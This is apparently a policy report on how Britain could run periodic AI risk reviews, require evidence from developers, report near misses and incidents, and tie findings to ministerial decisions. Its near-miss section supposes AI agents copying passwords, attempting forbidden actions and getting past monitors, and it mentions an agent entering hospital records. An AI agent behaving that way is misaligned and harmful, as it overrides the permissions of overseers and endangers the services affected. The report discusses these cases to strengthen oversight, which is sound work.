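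The possible loss of cooperation is hardest to judge. A company that helps voluntarily may lend engineers, explain odd results and mention problems that no form covers. Once the law sets a minimum, its lawyers may advise it to provide no more. But under a voluntary system, testers depend on the company's permission, which gives them a reason not to annoy it.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body offers a way to reduce the problem. It can compel hospitals to provide information, but the law generally stops it from disclosing what witnesses tell it, and its investigations don't assign blame, so people who have to answer its questions have less reason to fear the consequences. AI law could copy this approach for near misses, while keeping penalties for companies that conceal serious harm.

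*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that companies should design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but must disclose their evidence so that government can check it. It prefers this to fixing detailed rules too early, but accepts that California must make sure the state receives enough information on serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

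A periodic review seems to need evidence more than control. The law should guarantee reviewers four things: access to the strongest models before release, regular information on how companies use their models internally, incident reports, and aggregate data on how people use chatbots for health and schoolwork. Everything else can remain voluntary.

Even with such a law, the third premise would hold better for some risks than for others. A British law could bind American and Chinese developers as a condition of selling in Britain, but a company could choose not to sell there. No law can recover the logs of an open-weight model that a criminal runs at home. Government can already get good evidence on what released models can do, but its evidence on internal use and near misses will stay incomplete as long as companies choose what to share.

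### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when an AI agent copies a password and tries to use it before a monitor stops it. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than disasters. If a company's agents tried forbidden passwords twice as often this quarter as last, reviewers could raise a risk rating before anyone was hurt.

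There may be too many near misses to report one by one. Suppose a developer's agents attempt a million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent tries something it shouldn't. That makes 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. The health service in England has long had this problem. Its staff file more than two million patient safety reports a year, most of them about events that caused no harm.

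Developers could instead send monthly totals for familiar kinds of near miss, along with the number of tasks their agents performed. Without that number, officials couldn't tell whether agents were behaving worse or just doing more work. Developers would write a full report only when a near miss was the first of its kind or got past more than one safeguard. They would also need a common definition of a near miss, or a developer whose monitors caught more of them would appear to have worse agents.

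Britain has started to consider this. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a set of measures, but the language varies a good deal from one to the next:

| Measure | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| AISI tests of the latest models | Under way |
| Plans by the NCSC and AISI for responding to incidents that involve AI agents | Under way, with no completion date |
| Wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | A commitment, without a published target |
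| Support for checking developers' claims about their systems | Details promised "in the coming months" |
| A way to identify and report near misses | The government "will look at" it |
| Stronger protection for hospitals and utilities, including against loss of control, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government "will explore" it |

The work on testing and response is real, but the announcement doesn't yet require any developer to report anything. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had written to the Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

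The Bill may also leave officials without evidence held by AI companies, because it mainly concerns organisations that run or supply essential services. If an AI agent got into a hospital's records, the hospital might have to report it. The hospital could say when the agent got in and what it touched, but officials would also need a report from the company that ran the agent, because only the company would have logs of what the agent was trying to do.

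The response plans could be the most valuable item. The government expects a major incident involving AI agents to spread faster and wider than the emergencies it usually handles. A written report within 15 days would help the next review, but it wouldn't help officials stop an agent that was moving between hospitals that afternoon. To do that, they need a telephone number at each developer that someone answers at night, and a drill to test it.

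### Four ways to connect a finding to a decision

The fourth premise is that reviews change decisions. Suppose a review finds that a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals has become much more likely, and that most hospitals have nobody watching their networks at night. The law could prescribe the next step or leave it to the minister.

The lightest option is to publish the finding without requiring anyone to act on it. Journalists and opposition MPs may take it up, and hospital managers can use it to ask for money, but in a busy week it may go unnoticed.

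A duty to respond by a set date makes a review's findings harder to ignore. Parliament already expects this for its own committees' reports. For example, the government has two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. But a minister can meet the deadline by welcoming the report without promising to do anything. The duty should therefore also require the minister to accept each serious finding, reject it with reasons, or propose something else, and to name an official, a budget and a completion date for anything accepted.

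Automatic action removes the minister's discretion. A law might halt any model that crossed a threshold on a hacking test. This is quick and hard to lobby against, but it works badly if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2% of new models are truly too dangerous to release, and that the test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is then

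(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

Nearly three in four automatic halts would stop a model that was safe to release. That error rate could be acceptable if a halt lasted a week while testers ran a second test, but not if it lasted a year. Automatic action best suits steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a retest, a warning to hospitals or the release of money already set aside for network monitoring.

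The last option is a power to stop a model. The Commons committee thinks Britain needs one, and the European Commission already has one under the AI Act. Ministers should have this power for emergencies, but it would not replace a review. It couldn't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and it wouldn't help pupils who are slowly losing the ability to write. Stopping a popular model could also do harm, because every hospital that relied on it would lose access. The review's record of which services depend on which model would help a minister decide whether to use the power.

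### What happened under the Climate Change Act

Britain already has a law that requires the government to respond to regular risk assessments. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must report to Parliament every five years on the risks from climate change, then publish a programme of objectives and policies to deal with them. The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, advises on the assessment and reports every two years on the programme's progress, and ministers must reply to these progress reports.

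The government has followed the procedure, publishing assessments in 2012, 2017 and 2022 and a programme the year after each. Its preparations have been much less impressive. In 2023 the committee examined 45 outcomes the country would need to cope with a changing climate, and found fully credible plans for only five. It did not find enough evidence for any of the 45 that the danger was falling as fast as it should. In 2025 it again could not rate progress on the ground as good for any outcome.

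England's rule on overheating in new homes shows how slowly a finding can lead to regulation. The 2012 assessment covered the danger of heat to people's health, but England did not require builders to limit overheating in new homes until June 2022. In 2021, the committee had reported that more than 570,000 homes built since its previous assessment were not resilient to future high temperatures. The assessments probably helped bring about the rule, though nobody can show how long it would have taken without them.

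The courts have not made the government act faster. Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, argued that the objectives in the 2023 programme were too vague to be lawful, but the High Court rejected the claim in October 2024.

The same Act has a better record on limiting greenhouse gas emissions, which it does through carbon budgets that each cap the total over five years. The UK met the first three, and by 2023 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. The financial crisis and the switch from coal to gas and wind helped, so the law doesn't account for all of this. But failure to meet a numerical carbon budget is clearer than failure to prepare for heatwaves, which a minister can dispute by pointing to a programme.

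An AI review should therefore turn its main findings into numerical targets wherever it can. "By March 2028, 95% of hospitals will have someone watching their network every night" is harder to falsely claim as a success than "Improve hospital cyber resilience." Reviews would also have to be more frequent and responses faster, because five years between assessments and another year before the response would be far too slow for hacking.

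California provides a more encouraging example. In 2024 the governor called together a group of AI experts. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which built on their report. In September 2026 he ordered officials to recommend changes within 59 days, and the recommendations came out two days late. But conditions were favourable, because the governor had asked for the advice and wanted to act, having vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A periodic review will sometimes give ministers findings they didn't ask for and don't want.

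The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore mixed. A legal duty can make a government publish and reply on time, but it won't by itself make the government spend money. Measurable targets and regular outside checks make that spending more likely.

### Who should own the review, and who should challenge it

In Britain, the Cabinet Office is best placed to run the review. It already runs the national risk assessment, can follow up with the lead departments, and is not tied to one sector. AISI and the NCSC would supply most of the technical evidence. If AISI ran the review, it would have to rate risks to schools and hospitals, although it does not study those risks, and publicly judging companies could jeopardise its access to their models.

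This arrangement could also work with or without a dedicated AI regulator, because a review would send its findings to whoever held the powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants such a regulator and thinks AISI's work is disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In a speech on Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposes a single regulator and says existing ones should follow common principles.

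The Cabinet Office has a conflict of interest. The minister for AI works there and also has a post in the business department, so a bad rating could go to the same person who promotes the technology. Someone else has to check the work. A small committee set up by law, like the Climate Change Committee, could see all the evidence, including anything secret, and publish its own view of each rating on the same day. Members should have fixed terms so that a minister couldn't remove them for disagreeing. The National Audit Office could later check whether departments had done what they promised.

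Finding independent members will be difficult because many specialists move between companies and government. Two people who helped write *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and the California office that receives companies' reports, respectively. A ban on anyone with industry experience would exclude many of the people who understand the models. It would be more practical to publish members' past employers and financial interests, and keep them out of decisions about companies they recently worked for.

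The review will need a classified edition and a public one. Officials should base both on the same scenarios and scores. The public entry on hospitals could give the risk's likelihood and impact, the change since the last edition, the confidence level, and what the health department will do and by when. The classified entry would also name the supplier that half the hospitals depend on and include any intelligence about who might attack it.

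To make the public edition easier to trust, officials should say when secret evidence changed a rating, even if they can't describe the evidence. They should also mark each cut, as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does with asterisks in its published reports. Readers could then see how much is missing, and the challenge committee could check that the cuts protect security and not a minister's reputation.

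### When a review becomes an excuse

Some critics fear that governments will publish reviews instead of acting. A minister who doesn't want to regulate can wait for the next edition, and officials who spend all year producing ratings may have little time left to reduce the risks. The climate programme supports this objection, since the government kept publishing assessments while builders put up homes that would overheat.

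One safeguard is a rule that no department may delay a measure because a review is coming. Hospitals can justify watching their networks at night, and Parliament can require incident reports, without another rating. The review's owner should also begin each edition by listing the promises from the previous one and stating which the government kept. If a department has broken the same promise twice, its minister should have to explain why in person to a parliamentary committee.

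The review should have to justify itself as well. It is worth its cost if

chance of changing a decision × benefit of the better decision > cost of the review

Suppose an edition of the review costs £5 million and could lead to a decision worth £100 million, such as fixing a weakness before an attack instead of after. It would pay for itself if it had more than a 5% chance of causing that decision. To tell which decisions the review caused, officials should record what each department planned to do before it saw the findings. If three editions in a row change nothing important, the government should cut the review back and spend the money on hospitals.
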